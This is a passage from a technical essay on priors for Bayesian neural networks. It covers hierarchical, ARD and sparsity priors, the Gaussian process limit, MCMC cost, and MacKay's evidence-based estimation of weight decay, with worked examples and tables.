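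The theorems in favour of the Jeffreys prior do not really answer this objection, since they concern the limit of unlimited data, where Abbott and Machta accept them. A better defence is that a raw count of parameters can greatly overstate how much a Bayesian model learns. Banerjee (2025) shows this in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, and measures the difference by an effective dimension that depends on the prior. In Gaussian regression the effective dimension is tied exactly to the degrees of freedom of ridge regression, the $g$ of the weight-decay example. Lee's practical defence is to keep the network small, and he recommends pairing the flat prior with a method for choosing the number of hidden units. His abalone network had 19 weights and 3,133 training cases. Abbott and Machta would agree with this advice, since they think Bayesians need model selection only to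 avoid this bias.

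## The case for hierarchical priors

Lee's flat prior works best with a small network because it does not constrain a large one. A hierarchical prior allows a large network and constrains it through shrinkage, which works only if the scale of the prior is about right. The right scale depends on how steep the true function is, as in the four-point example, and nobody knows that in advance. The argument for a hierarchical prior is that the scale is an unknown quantity like any other, so it should have a distribution, and predictions should average over it.

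*MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022) shows random functions from a network with 1,000 hidden units. The functions are much wigglier when the input-to-hidden weights have a standard deviation of 5 than when they have a standard deviation of 1. Since the right amount of wiggliness is usually unknown, Neal gives this standard deviation a prior that spans a few orders of magnitude. Lampinen and Vehtari describe the result as an average over models of all complexities, weighted by their posterior probability. Fixing $\alpha$ at a guess treats the number that overfitting depends on most as if it were known with certainty.

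### Why the constants at the top matter less

Lee objected that the user still has to guess the constants in a hyperprior. The reply is that a bad guess does less damage higher in the hierarchy, and Lee grants that each added level reduces the influence of the choice at the top.

The earlier example of a Gaussian mean shows this. With $\alpha$ fixed, the estimate of $\mu$ was 1.6 for $\alpha = 1$ and 1.995 for $\alpha = 0.01$. With even odds on the two values, it was 1.74. With odds of four to one in favour of $\alpha = 1$, the estimate is 1.65, and with four to one in favour of $\alpha = 0.01$, it is 1.87. Even this large change in the hyperprior moves the estimate only about half as far as changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01.

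The effect is much stronger when many weights share a scale. Suppose 20 weights with a mean square of 1 have the same $\alpha$. Their joint density is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ times as high under $\alpha = 1$ as under $\alpha = 0.01$, so four-to-one odds in the hyperprior make almost no difference. In a real network the data only partly determine the weights, so the evidence about $\alpha$ is weaker, but it still accumulates across the weights in the group.

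Goel and DeGroot proved in 1981 that the higher a hyperparameter is in the hierarchy, the less information the data contain about it. Lampinen and Vehtari cite this result and conclude that predictions are less sensitive to choices at the higher levels. This follows because mutual information is symmetric, so if the data contain little information about a hyperparameter, the hyperparameter contains equally little about the data. However, mutual information is an average over the hyperprior, so the result does not protect against choosing an extreme constant.

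### The Müller–Rios Insua prior

Müller and Rios Insua's prior has three levels. At the bottom are the weights:

$$\beta_j \sim N(\mu_\beta, \sigma_\beta^2), \qquad \gamma_j \sim N(\mu_\gamma, S_\gamma).$$

All the output weights share one mean $\mu_\beta$ and one variance $\sigma_\beta^2$. Each hidden unit has a vector $\gamma_j$ of incoming weights, and these vectors share a mean vector $\mu_\gamma$ and a covariance matrix $S_\gamma$. The middle level consists of the distributions of these shared quantities, which are Gaussian for $\mu_\beta$ and $\mu_\gamma$, inverse-gamma for $\sigma_\beta^2$, and inverse-Wishart (the matrix version of the inverse-gamma) for $S_\gamma$. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ also has an inverse-gamma distribution. The top level consists of the constants of these distributions, for which Müller and Rios Insua suggest default values.

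The covariance matrix $S_\gamma$ allows a hidden unit's intercept and slopes to be correlated, which is useful because the unit's position depends on their ratio. With 10 inputs, though, $S_\gamma$ has 66 distinct entries, and a network with 20 hidden units provides only 20 vectors from which to estimate them, so the inverse-Wishart constants still have some influence.

These distributions make sampling easier because each is conjugate, meaning that given values for all the other quantities, the posterior for the remaining one has the same form as its prior. A program can therefore draw the output weights and all the hyperparameters exactly and, as in Lee's sampler, use a random walk for the $\gamma$'s.

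### Neal's prior and automatic relevance determination

Neal's 1996 prior centres every weight on zero and puts all the structure into the scales. In the version that Lee describes, the standard deviation of a weight is the product of one factor for the node it leaves and one for the node it enters:

$$\gamma_{jh} \sim N\big(0,\ \sigma_{\text{in},h}^2\,\sigma_{a,j}^2\big), \qquad \beta_j \sim N\big(0,\ \sigma_{\text{out},j}^2\,\sigma_o^2\big).$$

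All weights leaving input $h$ share the factor $\sigma_{\text{in},h}$, and all weights entering hidden unit $j$ share $\sigma_{a,j}$. Each output weight has its own factor, $\sigma_{\text{out},j}$, and all output weights share $\sigma_o$. The factors and the noise scale have inverse-gamma distributions, whose constants are at the top of the hierarchy. A network with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units has more than 50 of these factors. They let the posterior reduce one input's influence throughout the network, or shrink a single hidden unit, without affecting the rest.

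The part that concerns the inputs is automatic relevance determination (ARD), which gives the weights leaving each input their own variance so that useless inputs can shrink away. Writing $v_h$ for the variance of the weights from input $h$, ARD has three levels:

$$\gamma_{jh} \sim N(0, v_h), \qquad 1/v_h \sim \text{gamma with mean } 1/v_*, \qquad 1/v_* \sim \text{gamma}.$$

The top-level quantity $v_*$ sets the typical variance for an input, and the shape of the middle gamma distribution determines how much the variance can differ between inputs.

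The hierarchical prior works through feedback between the weights and their variance. Suppose for simplicity that $v_h$ has an inverse-gamma prior with shape $a$ and scale $b$. Given the weights, its posterior is inverse-gamma with shape $a + H/2$ and scale $b + \frac12\sum_j \gamma_{jh}^2$. Take $a = 1$, $b = 0.01$ and $H = 20$. If the weights from a useless input are about 0.1 in size, the mean of $v_h$ is 0.011, which gives a weight-decay penalty of $1/v_h \approx 90$. If the weights from a useful input are about 2, the mean is 4 and the penalty is 0.25. The useless input's weights then shrink further, while the useful input's weights are barely penalized. With a single shared variance, both sets of weights would get the same intermediate penalty.

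The fitted $v_h$ reflects how nonlinear an input's effect is more than how important the input is. Lampinen and Vehtari tested ARD on a sum of eight functions, one per input, scaled so that leaving out any input would harm the predictions equally. The inputs with linear effects had the smallest ARD variances. A hidden unit produces a nearly straight line only in the middle of its S-curve, so a linear effect requires small incoming weights and a larger output weight to compensate. Lampinen and Vehtari advise caution in using ARD to rank or remove inputs, but still recommend it as a prior, because the assumption that all inputs have the same variance is stronger and usually false.

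### Keeping the function's scale fixed as the network grows

Any prior for a large network has to account for the number of hidden units. Suppose the output weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_\beta$, and the intercept has variance $\sigma_0^2$. The cross terms vanish on average, so the prior variance of the function at a point $x$ is

$$\operatorname{Var} f(x) = \sigma_0^2 + H\,\sigma_\beta^2\,E\big[\Psi(\gamma' x)^2\big].$$

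The expectation does not depend on $H$. If $\sigma_\beta$ stays the same as the network grows, the variance grows in proportion to $H$. If $\sigma_\beta = \omega/\sqrt{H}$ for some constant $\omega$, the factor $H$ cancels and the variance stays fixed.

For hidden units that are practically steps, each output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expectation is $\frac12$. Leaving out the intercept, this gives:

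| Hidden units $H$ | $\sigma_\beta$ | Standard deviation of $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 22.4 |
| 10 | $\sqrt{2/10} = 0.447$ | 1 |
| 1,000 | $\sqrt{2/1000} = 0.0447$ | 1 |

Without the scaling, enlarging the network from 10 to 1,000 units widens the function's prior range from roughly ±4 to ±44. Such a range is absurd for standardised data, and a prior that wide hardly shrinks anything.

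In the four-point example, the original network had one step in each gap between data points, and $\alpha = 1$ gave the fit 1, 2, 2, 3, with a squared error of 1 against the true line. With 100 steps in each gap, the network has 300 hidden units, and the fitted jump across a gap is the sum of 100 output weights. If each weight still has variance 1, the jump has variance 100, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 0.01$ in the small network. The fit becomes 0.03, 2.95, 1.05, 3.97, almost exactly the noisy data, and the error rises to 4.6. If each weight instead has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, the jump has variance 1 again and the fit returns to 1, 2, 2, 3, so the network with 300 hidden units overfits no more than the one with 3.

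The scaling relies on the output weights having mean zero. Under the Müller–Rios Insua prior, they share an uncertain mean $\mu_\beta$, which adds a variance term that grows as $H^2$. The constants for $\mu_\beta$ would therefore need to shrink as $1/H$.

### The Gaussian process limit

With the $1/\sqrt{H}$ scaling, $f(x)$ is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its prior distribution becomes Gaussian as $H$ grows. The same argument applies jointly to the function's values at any set of inputs. A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process, and its covariance here is

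$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) = \sigma_0^2 + \omega^2\,E\big[\Psi(\gamma' x)\,\Psi(\gamma' x')\big].$$

The distribution of the $\gamma$'s determines what the functions look like. According to Neal, smooth hidden units produce smooth functions, where the correlation between nearby points falls with the square of the distance. Step-shaped units produce jagged functions that locally resemble Brownian motion, and the correlation falls in proportion to the distance. The limit also holds for deeper networks, because the argument applies to each layer in turn.

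Neal concluded from this that there is no need to keep a network small to avoid overfitting. Maximum likelihood would overfit drastically with a large network, but averaging over the posterior need not. Once the network is large, further hidden units barely change the prior over functions, so they barely change the posterior. The scales of the weights, which are inferred from the data, control complexity. Neal also argued that a small network is a poor model, since the true function is seldom a sum of a few S-curves.

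Neal expects overfitting to disappear only for someone who has chosen the model and prior well, and he still considers it prudent to hold out some data in practice. A fixed but badly chosen $\omega$ overfits or underfits at any network size, which is why the scaling argument needs a hierarchical prior.

The limit also makes the neural network unnecessary, because a Gaussian process with a known covariance can make predictions through matrix operations alone. Every output weight tends to zero, and no single hidden unit matters. The prior therefore gives almost no probability to a single unit that represents a distinctive feature of the data, such as one sharp jump. When a network has several outputs, they become independent, so nothing learned for one helps with the others.

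Heavier tails avoid this. If the output weights have a Cauchy distribution with a width proportional to $1/H$, the prior still has a limit, but a few units keep substantial weights however large the network becomes. Outputs can then share features if the weights from each hidden unit to the different outputs are dependent. Because there is no practical way to compute with this limit directly, Neal suggests that finite networks might be useful after all.

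### From a Gaussian to a Student-t

Hierarchical priors produce such heavy tails without any special effort. Let a single weight $w$ have variance $v$, and let $v$ have an inverse-gamma distribution with shape $a$ and scale $b$. Averaging over $v$ gives

$$p(w) = \int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-w^2/2v}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\;\frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\,v^{-a-1}e^{-b/v}\,dv \;\propto\; \int_0^\infty v^{-(a+\frac12)-1}\,e^{-(b + w^2/2)/v}\,dv.$$

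The last integrand is an inverse-gamma density without its constant, with shape $a + \frac12$ and scale $b + w^2/2$. Its integral is therefore proportional to $(b + w^2/2)^{-(a+1/2)}$, and

$$p(w) \propto \Big(1 + \frac{w^2}{2b}\Big)^{-(a+\frac12)}.$$

This is a Student-t distribution with $2a$ degrees of freedom and scale $\sqrt{b/a}$, which is a Cauchy distribution when $a = \frac12$. Far from zero, its density falls only as a power of $w$, whereas a Gaussian density falls as $e^{-\alpha w^2/2}$.

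To see the effect on shrinkage, differentiate $-\log p(w)$. A Gaussian prior pulls a weight towards zero with force $\alpha w$, which grows with the weight. The Student-t prior pulls with force

$$\frac{2a+1}{2b + w^2}\,w,$$

so the fraction takes the place of $\alpha$, and it depends on the weight. For a Cauchy prior with scale 0.1 ($a = \frac12$, $b = 0.005$), the effective $\alpha$ is about 200 for a weight of 0.01, 2 for a weight of 1, and 0.2 for a weight of 3. Small weights shrink nearly to nothing, and large ones stay nearly where the data put them.

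This result has two qualifications. If 20 weights share one variance, as in ARD, they have a joint Student-t distribution and tend to be small or large together. If each weight instead has its own variance, whose prior has fixed constants $a$ and $b$, the extra level only replaces one fixed prior with another of a different shape. The earlier argument that top-level constants lose their influence does not apply in this case, because each variance is estimated from only one weight.

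### Laplace, horseshoe and other sparsity priors

Other distributions for $v$ give other priors, known collectively as scale mixtures of Gaussians. Many of them are designed to encourage sparsity, with most weights near zero and a few large.

| Distribution of the variance | Prior on the weight | Pull on a large weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Gaussian | Grows in proportion to $w$ |
| Exponential | Laplace | Constant |
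| Inverse-gamma | Student-t | Falls as $1/w$ |
| Square of a half-Cauchy variable | Horseshoe | Falls as $1/w$ |

The Laplace prior is the Bayesian counterpart of a penalty on the weights' absolute values. It can make weights exactly zero at the posterior mode, but it also shrinks every large weight by the same amount.

Carvalho, Polson and Scott introduced the horseshoe around 2010 to shrink small weights fully without affecting large ones. The standard deviation of each weight is $\tau\lambda_j$, where $\tau$ is shared by all the weights and each $\lambda_j$ has a half-Cauchy distribution. If $\tau = 1$ and a weight has one direct observation with noise variance 1, the estimate is the observation times $1 - \kappa_j$, where $\kappa_j = 1/(1+\lambda_j^2)$. The prior density of $\kappa_j$ is U-shaped, like a horseshoe, and about 41% of its mass lies within 0.1 of either 0 (no shrinkage) or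 1 (complete shrinkage). The Student-t prior puts much less mass near complete shrinkage, because its inverse-gamma density for the weight's variance is practically zero at very small values.

Hierarchical priors are a natural choice for a network that must reproduce a sudden jump. A hidden unit makes a sharp jump only if its incoming weight is large, and a Gaussian prior penalises large weights. In *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (October 2026), Habscheid and Glaubitz give the variances a generalised gamma distribution, which includes the exponential and inverse-gamma distributions as special cases.

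Habscheid and Glaubitz's main new idea is to give each hidden unit's intercept and slope the same variance, up to a constant factor $c^2$ for the intercept. With one input, the unit's jump lies at $-\gamma_{j0}/\gamma_{j1}$. If the intercept and slope have independent heavy-tailed priors, a unit with an unusually large slope usually has an ordinary intercept, so this ratio is small and the sharpest jumps cluster around $x = 0$. If they share a variance, it cancels from the ratio, and the jump's position has a Cauchy distribution with scale $c$, however steep the jump. With $c = 2$, about 30% of units have their jump between −1 and 1, and these jumps are spread fairly evenly.

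For computation they alternate between two steps. The first trains the network in the ordinary way with a separate penalty $w^2/2v$ on each weight. The second updates the variances exactly. For an inverse-gamma hyperprior with one variance per weight, the update is

$$v = \frac{b + w^2/2}{a + 3/2}.$$

They repeat this from 50 random starting points and treat the spread of the 50 fitted functions as the uncertainty. This procedure finds modes of the posterior rather than averaging over it, and they call it a heuristic.

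Their first experiment used a network with four hidden layers of 64 units to recover a piecewise constant signal from 50 noisy observations. The table shows the total absolute error of the average fit, relative to the size of the signal.

| Prior | Error with standard starting weights | Error with starting weights drawn from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Cauchy | 0.116 | 1.49 |
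| Hierarchical | 0.192 | 0.111 |

The hierarchical prior gave the best result, but only by a small margin, and it was the worst of the three with standard starting weights. Its advantage was larger on a score that also penalises misplaced confidence, where lower is better. It scored 0.038, while the best scores for the Cauchy and Gaussian priors were 0.048 and 0.061. Its intervals were somewhat too wide. The Cauchy prior's intervals were too narrow, by a greater margin, because nearly all 50 networks had converged to the same solution. The Cauchy prior became more competitive when there was little noise.

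On a second problem, which required removing both blur and noise, the errors were 0.148 for the hierarchical prior, 0.197 for the Gaussian and 0.863 for the Cauchy. A third experiment reconstructed the starting state of a two-dimensional wave from 484 later observations. The overall error was 0.211, and both error and uncertainty were greatest along the edges. This experiment did not include a comparison with other priors.

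These results favour heavy tails for functions with jumps, but they do not show how much the hierarchy contributed. The Gaussian prior had a fixed scale of 1 in every layer and the Cauchy prior a fixed scale of 0.1, whereas the hierarchical prior had a much larger scale in the first layer, to encourage sharp jumps, and scales that decreased with width in later layers. A Gaussian prior with scales chosen as carefully would have been a fairer comparison.

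### Many constants, little guidance

Habscheid and Glaubitz's prior has five constants to set, and Neal's prior can have dozens. Lee shows how much these constants can matter by fitting ozone levels against the day of the year under five priors. The Müller–Rios Insua prior, at its suggested defaults, was highly informative and gave a very smooth curve. Neal's prior, with example constants that Lee picked, produced very little shrinkage, and its curve followed many small features of the data. Lee notes that other constants would have produced heavy shrinkage.

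Lampinen and Vehtari nevertheless report that results are generally not very sensitive to the choice of hyperprior. This is compatible with Lee's example. An inverse-gamma distribution with a large shape parameter is so concentrated that it practically fixes the variance, which makes the hierarchical prior as informative as ordinary weight decay. Lampinen and Vehtari use a shape parameter that gives the hyperprior the influence of half an observation, which a group of 20 weights easily outweighs. Lee's example shows that a hierarchical prior can be informative by accident, so a user should check the constants, but it does not show that reasonable vague settings give different results.

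Neal checks a prior by drawing functions from it and looking at them. Few people have an opinion about the inverse-gamma shape for a hidden unit, but many can tell that a sampled curve is too jagged for ozone levels. Judging the sampled functions becomes harder with more than one or two inputs, and Neal admits that complex models may be difficult to interpret in practice.

Averaging over hyperparameter values leaves the form of each distribution fixed. When Lampinen and Vehtari tested a Bayesian network that assumed Gaussian noise on data they had generated with heavier-tailed noise, it did slightly worse than a simple committee of early-stopped networks. To fix this, they added another level to the hierarchy, modelling the noise as Student-t with unknown degrees of freedom between 2 and 50. This range covers both nearly Gaussian and very heavy-tailed noise.

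### Inverse-gamma hyperpriors that only look vague

Researchers often express ignorance about a variance with an inverse-gamma prior whose two parameters are set to the same small number, such as 0.001. Andrew Gelman warned in 2006 that this prior can be far from vague, because the posterior can depend strongly on the number chosen when the data are compatible with a variance near zero. His main example was a comparison of coaching programmes in eight schools, where the spread between schools might well have been zero.

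The cause is the factor $e^{-b/v}$ in the density. At $v = b/20$ it is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so $b$ acts as a soft lower bound on the variance. This is awkward for ARD, which is supposed to let the variance of a useless input approach zero. With 10 inputs, there are also only 10 variances from which to estimate the top-level quantity $v_*$, a problem much like estimating the spread between Gelman's schools.

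The objection applies to one family of hyperpriors, not to hierarchical priors in general. Gelman recommended a uniform or half-Cauchy distribution on the standard deviation, and neither keeps it away from zero. A uniform distribution with no upper limit is improper, however, so the posterior may be improper too. The half-Cauchy need not make sampling harder, because it is equivalent to giving the variance an inverse-gamma distribution whose scale has a gamma distribution. Adding that extra level makes exact draws possible again. Users who keep the plain inverse-gamma can set $b$ well below any variance that would affect the predictions, since an input whose weights are all about 0.01 contributes almost nothing.

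### The cost of sampling

Averaging over weights and scales together takes a lot of computation. Neal calls a simple random walk hopelessly slow for anything beyond toy problems. He uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the weights a random momentum, follows the gradient of the log posterior for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. Each proposal therefore moves much further than a step of a random walk. He updates the hyperparameters separately by drawing each from its distribution given the weights.

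These separate draws can be slow to explore the possible scales. Given $H$ weights, the posterior for their shared variance has a relative spread of only about $\sqrt{2/H}$, or 4.5% when $H = 1{,}000$. Each iteration therefore changes the variance by a few per cent, while the hyperprior may span several orders of magnitude. Lampinen and Vehtari found that 100 nearly independent samples could require tens of thousands of iterations and several hours of computing. They suspect that many published chains had not converged. An unconverged chain behaves rather like early stopping, so its good results might be due less to the prior than its users believed.

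Faster computers have helped, though not enough for the largest networks. In 2022 Neal sampled a network with 17,457 parameters that predicted the biological activity of molecules from 1,776 features, with hyperparameters for the relevance of features and of groups of features. The run took 10 million small steps and 10 hours on one graphics processor. Sampling a network with 239,370 parameters for the CIFAR-10 images took 11 days and 100,000 passes through the training data, whereas ordinary training on the same images needs at most a few hundred passes.

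For small and medium datasets, predictions that account for uncertainty about the scales are worth a wait of several hours. For larger networks, users have to accept an approximation that takes less computation, such as Habscheid and Glaubitz's repeated optimisation, which keeps the hierarchical prior but does not average over its scales.

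## The case for estimating the prior from the data

A hierarchical prior treats the scale of the weights as unknown and averages over it, which can take days of sampling for a large network. MacKay proposed estimating the scale instead, using the value of $\alpha$ that makes the observed data most probable. This takes little more computation than ordinary training.

MacKay also rejected the idea that a prior must record somebody's beliefs. *Bayesian Interpolation*, a 1992 companion to his paper on neural networks, treats every prior as a hypothesis about the world, so a user can try many priors and compare them by their evidence. On this view it matters little that nobody has an opinion about an individual weight, because a poor prior will have low evidence.

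The alternative is to choose $\alpha$ to minimize the error on held-out data. MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, lists four advantages of using the evidence instead. All the data can go into training, $\alpha$ can change while the network trains, the evidence is less noisy than a validation error, and its gradient makes it possible to set many constants at once. He had demonstrated the difference in noise in the 1992 paper by fitting a curve to 37 points. The evidence peaked at $\alpha = 2.5$, with an error bar from 1.3 to 5.0. Two test sets, each more than twice as large as the training set, gave best values of $\alpha$ that differed by more than the width of that error bar.

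### The log evidence, term by term

The evidence for $\alpha$ is the integral of $p(D \mid w)\,p(w \mid \alpha)$ over the weights. The Laplace approximation turns this integrand into a Gaussian bump centred on the posterior mode $\hat w$. The integral is then the height of the bump times its volume, which is $(2\pi)^{K/2}|A|^{-1/2}$, with $A$ the matrix of second derivatives at $\hat w$, as before. Taking logarithms,

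$$\log p(D \mid \alpha) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w) + \log p(\hat w \mid \alpha) + \frac{K}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac12 \log |A|.$$

The matrix $A$ has two parts. The prior contributes $\alpha$ in every direction, and the data term contributes a curvature matrix $B$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$, each of which measures how sharply the data determine one direction in weight space. The determinant of $A$ is therefore the product of all the $\lambda_k + \alpha$. After substituting the Gaussian prior, the factors of $2\pi$ cancel:

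$$\log p(D \mid \alpha) \approx \underbrace{-\frac{S(\hat w)}{2\sigma^2} - \frac n2 \log 2\pi\sigma^2}_{\text{fit}} \;\underbrace{-\,\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_k \hat w_k^2}_{\text{penalty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac12 \sum_k \log\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_k + \alpha}}_{\text{Occam factor}}.$$

The fit is the log likelihood of the best weights, and the penalty is ordinary weight decay. The last term is the logarithm of the Occam factor. In direction $k$ the prior has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and the posterior has $1/\sqrt{\lambda_k + \alpha}$, so the Occam factor is the fraction of the prior's volume that remains plausible given the data. (MacKay includes the penalty in the Occam factor.) A direction that the data do not determine has $\lambda_k = 0$ and adds nothing to the last term, so a model is not penalised merely for having superfluous weights.

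In the earlier example with four data points and three steps, the eigenvalues are 1.71, 0.5 and 0.29. Leaving out constants, the terms are:

| $\alpha$ | Fit | Penalty | Occam factor (log) | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −6.24 | −6.35 |
| 0.1 | −0.19 | −0.65 | −3.03 | −3.87 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.99 | −1.78 | −3.55 |
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −0.83 | −3.83 |
| 10 | −4.26 | −0.35 | −0.12 | −4.72 |

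The maximum is at $\alpha \approx 0.30$, where the fitted values are 0.53, 2.29, 1.71 and 3.47. Their squared error against the true line is 1.3, compared with 1.0 at $\alpha = 1$ and 5 at either extreme. Finding this $\alpha$ did not require guessing the slope of the line or holding out any of the four points.

As the prior approaches a flat one (top row of the table), the fit becomes perfect, but the Occam factor falls without limit, and so does the evidence. The Occam factor is also the reason for integrating over the weights before choosing $\alpha$. Maximising the joint density of the weights and $\alpha$ does not work, because the prior density grows without limit if every weight is zero and $\alpha$ increases.

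### The update for α

To find the maximum, differentiate the log evidence with respect to $\alpha$. The mode $\hat w$ moves as $\alpha$ changes, but it already maximises the sum of the fit and the penalty, so to first order its movement has no effect on them. That leaves

$$-\frac12\sum_k \hat w_k^2 + \frac{K}{2\alpha} - \frac12\sum_k \frac{1}{\lambda_k + \alpha} = 0.$$

Multiplying by $2\alpha$ and rearranging gives

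$$\alpha \sum_k \hat w_k^2 = \sum_k \Big(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\lambda_k + \alpha}\Big) = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \alpha} = g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{g}{\sum_k \hat w_k^2}.$$

This is the exact definition of $g$, the effective number of parameters. A direction adds nearly 1 to $g$ if the data determine it much more sharply than the prior does ($\lambda_k \gg \alpha$), and nearly 0 if $\lambda_k \ll \alpha$. The derivation is exact when the network is linear in its weights. Otherwise it is approximate, because it omits the change in the $\lambda$'s as $\hat w$ moves.

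The formula estimates the prior variance $1/\alpha$ as the sum of the squared weights divided by $g$. It divides by $g$ rather than $K$ because the prior has shrunk the other $K - g$ directions almost to zero, so they provide little information about the spread. The same calculation for the noise gives $\sigma^2 = S(\hat w)/(n - g)$, where $g$ replaces the number of coefficients that classical regression subtracts from $n$.

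Both formulas have $\alpha$ on each side, since $g$ and $\hat w$ depend on it, so the method iterates:

1. Choose starting values for $\alpha$ and $\sigma^2$, and random starting weights.
2. Train the network to minimise $S(w)/2\sigma^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum w_k^2$.
3. Compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the data term's curvature at the trained weights, and from them $g$.
4. Set $\alpha = g/\sum \hat w_k^2$ and $\sigma^2 = S(\hat w)/(n-g)$.
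5. Return to step 2, continuing from the current weights, until $\alpha$ and $\sigma^2$ settle.
6. Compute the log evidence, and repeat the whole procedure from other starting weights or with other networks to compare them.

In the four-point example, with $\sigma^2$ held at 1, the values of $\alpha$ are 1, 0.60, 0.44, 0.37, 0.33 and so on down to 0.30.

If each group of weights has its own $\alpha$, the update applies to each group separately, with that group's share of $g$. MacKay set 28 constants this way in every network he entered in a 1993 competition to predict a building's energy use. He cautioned that the joint maximum over many constants can be unrepresentative of the distribution as a whole, but he expected the method to be safe there because the relevances of different inputs should be roughly independent.

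Li, Dong and Zeng (2025), in *Sparsity via Hyperpriors*, analyse this problem for linear models in which every coefficient has its own variance. Let $p$ measure how well one component matches the data once the others have been accounted for, and let $q$ be the variance $p$ would have if that component were absent. Without a hyperprior, the estimated variance can be exactly zero only if $p^2 \le q$. Chance alone pushes $p^2$ above $q$ for about 32% of useless components, which would then stay in the model. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a hyperprior before maximising it. An exponential hyperprior with rate $c$ raises the threshold to $q + 2c$, which removes more components and makes the solution more stable under noise. They tested this on blurred images, not neural networks, and the user must again choose $c$.

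### Using the data twice

The method seems to choose a prior after looking at the data and then use the same data again to update it. MacKay had the same reaction when he first heard the idea. His answer is that the real prior is the hierarchical one, so the correct posterior is

$$p(w \mid D) = \int p(w \mid D, \alpha)\,p(\alpha \mid D)\,d\alpha,$$

and this uses the data once. If $p(\alpha \mid D)$ has a sharp peak at $\hat\alpha$, and $p(w \mid D, \alpha)$ changes little across that peak, the integral is close to $p(w \mid D, \hat\alpha)$. Empirical Bayes is then a shortcut to the hierarchical answer.

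MacKay's error bar on $\log\alpha$, a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/g}$, shows how sharp the peak is. In a network with $g = 100$, $\alpha$ is known to within about 14%, and ignoring the uncertainty should do little harm. In the four-point example $g$ is about 2, so $\alpha$ could easily be almost three times larger or smaller, and the approximation is poor. David Wolpert disputed the approximation on other grounds.

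The evidence also guards against overfitting in a way that the training error does not. By the rules of probability,

$$\log p(D \mid \alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, \alpha).$$

The evidence measures how well each observation is predicted from the ones before it. For this reason, *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) can describe it as a form of cross-validation on the training data. Maximising the evidence can still overfit slightly, because $\hat\alpha$ is fitted to all $n$ observations. The risk is small when only one constant is fitted and grows with the number of constants.

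### The robot arm

MacKay's main test of the method on neural networks was to predict the position of a robot arm's hand from the angles of its two joints. He trained about 100 networks on 200 input-output pairs, varying the number of hidden units and the starting weights. The evidence peaked at 10 to 12 hidden units. Beyond that, extra units still reduced the training error, but not by enough to offset the Occam factor's penalty.

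At first, however, networks with high evidence often predicted test data no better than networks with low evidence. MacKay took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model, and traced the problem to the prior, which used one $\alpha$ for all the weights.

With a Gaussian prior of fixed scale, the fitted function depends on the units of measurement, and estimating the scale does not fix this if all the weights share it. Measuring the joint angles in degrees instead of radians makes the input-to-hidden weights 57 times smaller but does not change the output weights. Changing the units of the hand's position rescales only the output weights. A single $\alpha$ cannot account for both changes, so two people with identical data in different units would get different fitted functions. This difference is an artefact of the prior, since the motion of an arm does not depend on the units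 used to measure it.

MacKay then gave separate values of $\alpha$ to the input-to-hidden weights, the hidden intercepts and the output weights, and estimated all three. With separate values, a change of units changes only the estimates of $\alpha$. The evidence for some solutions rose by a factor of $10^{30}$, and evidence now correlated well with test error.

With two coordinates for each of 200 hand positions, a factor of $10^{30}$ amounts to an improvement of about 19% in the probability of each number. Small improvements multiply over a dataset, which is why the evidence can separate priors whose fits look much alike. The test error was still essential here, because ranking the networks by evidence alone would have produced a winner under the faulty prior, with no warning. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay advises looking for disagreements between the evidence and the test error and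 treating them as a chance to improve the model, instead of giving up on the evidence and choosing $\alpha$ by test error. In his example of image reconstruction, the evidence-based choice of $\alpha$ gave disappointing pictures, which exposed a poor prior and led researchers to a better one.

The evidence can correlate poorly with test error even when the prior is not at fault. MacKay points out that test error is noisy, and that it usually measures a single fitted function, whereas the evidence concerns the whole posterior. Two models can also make identical predictions but have different evidence because one was more flexible before seeing the data.

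### Larger networks

For nearly thirty years the method was limited to small networks, because the matrix $A$ has $K^2$ entries, too many to store when $K$ is in the millions, and because MacKay's loop retrains the network after every update. Immer and colleagues removed both obstacles in 2021.

Immer and colleagues first replaced the exact curvature with the Gauss–Newton approximation, which for regression is $B \approx J'J/\sigma^2$. $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, which also appears in the Jeffreys prior. The approximation's eigenvalues are never negative, so the logarithms in the Occam factor always exist. They then simplified this matrix in two ways. One version treats the layers separately and writes each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix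 with a million rows by two with a thousand rows each. The version that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal. They found that diagonal approximations often work well for choosing hyperparameters, though they can be much worse for making predictions. MacKay had expected them to be "no good".

The second change was to update the prior during training. In their image experiments, they paused training after every ten passes through the data, took 100 gradient steps on the log evidence to adjust a separate $\alpha$ for each layer, and then resumed. This took about twice as long as an ordinary run, enough time for cross-validation to try two values of one hyperparameter. With one large network, they adjusted around 400 hyperparameters together.

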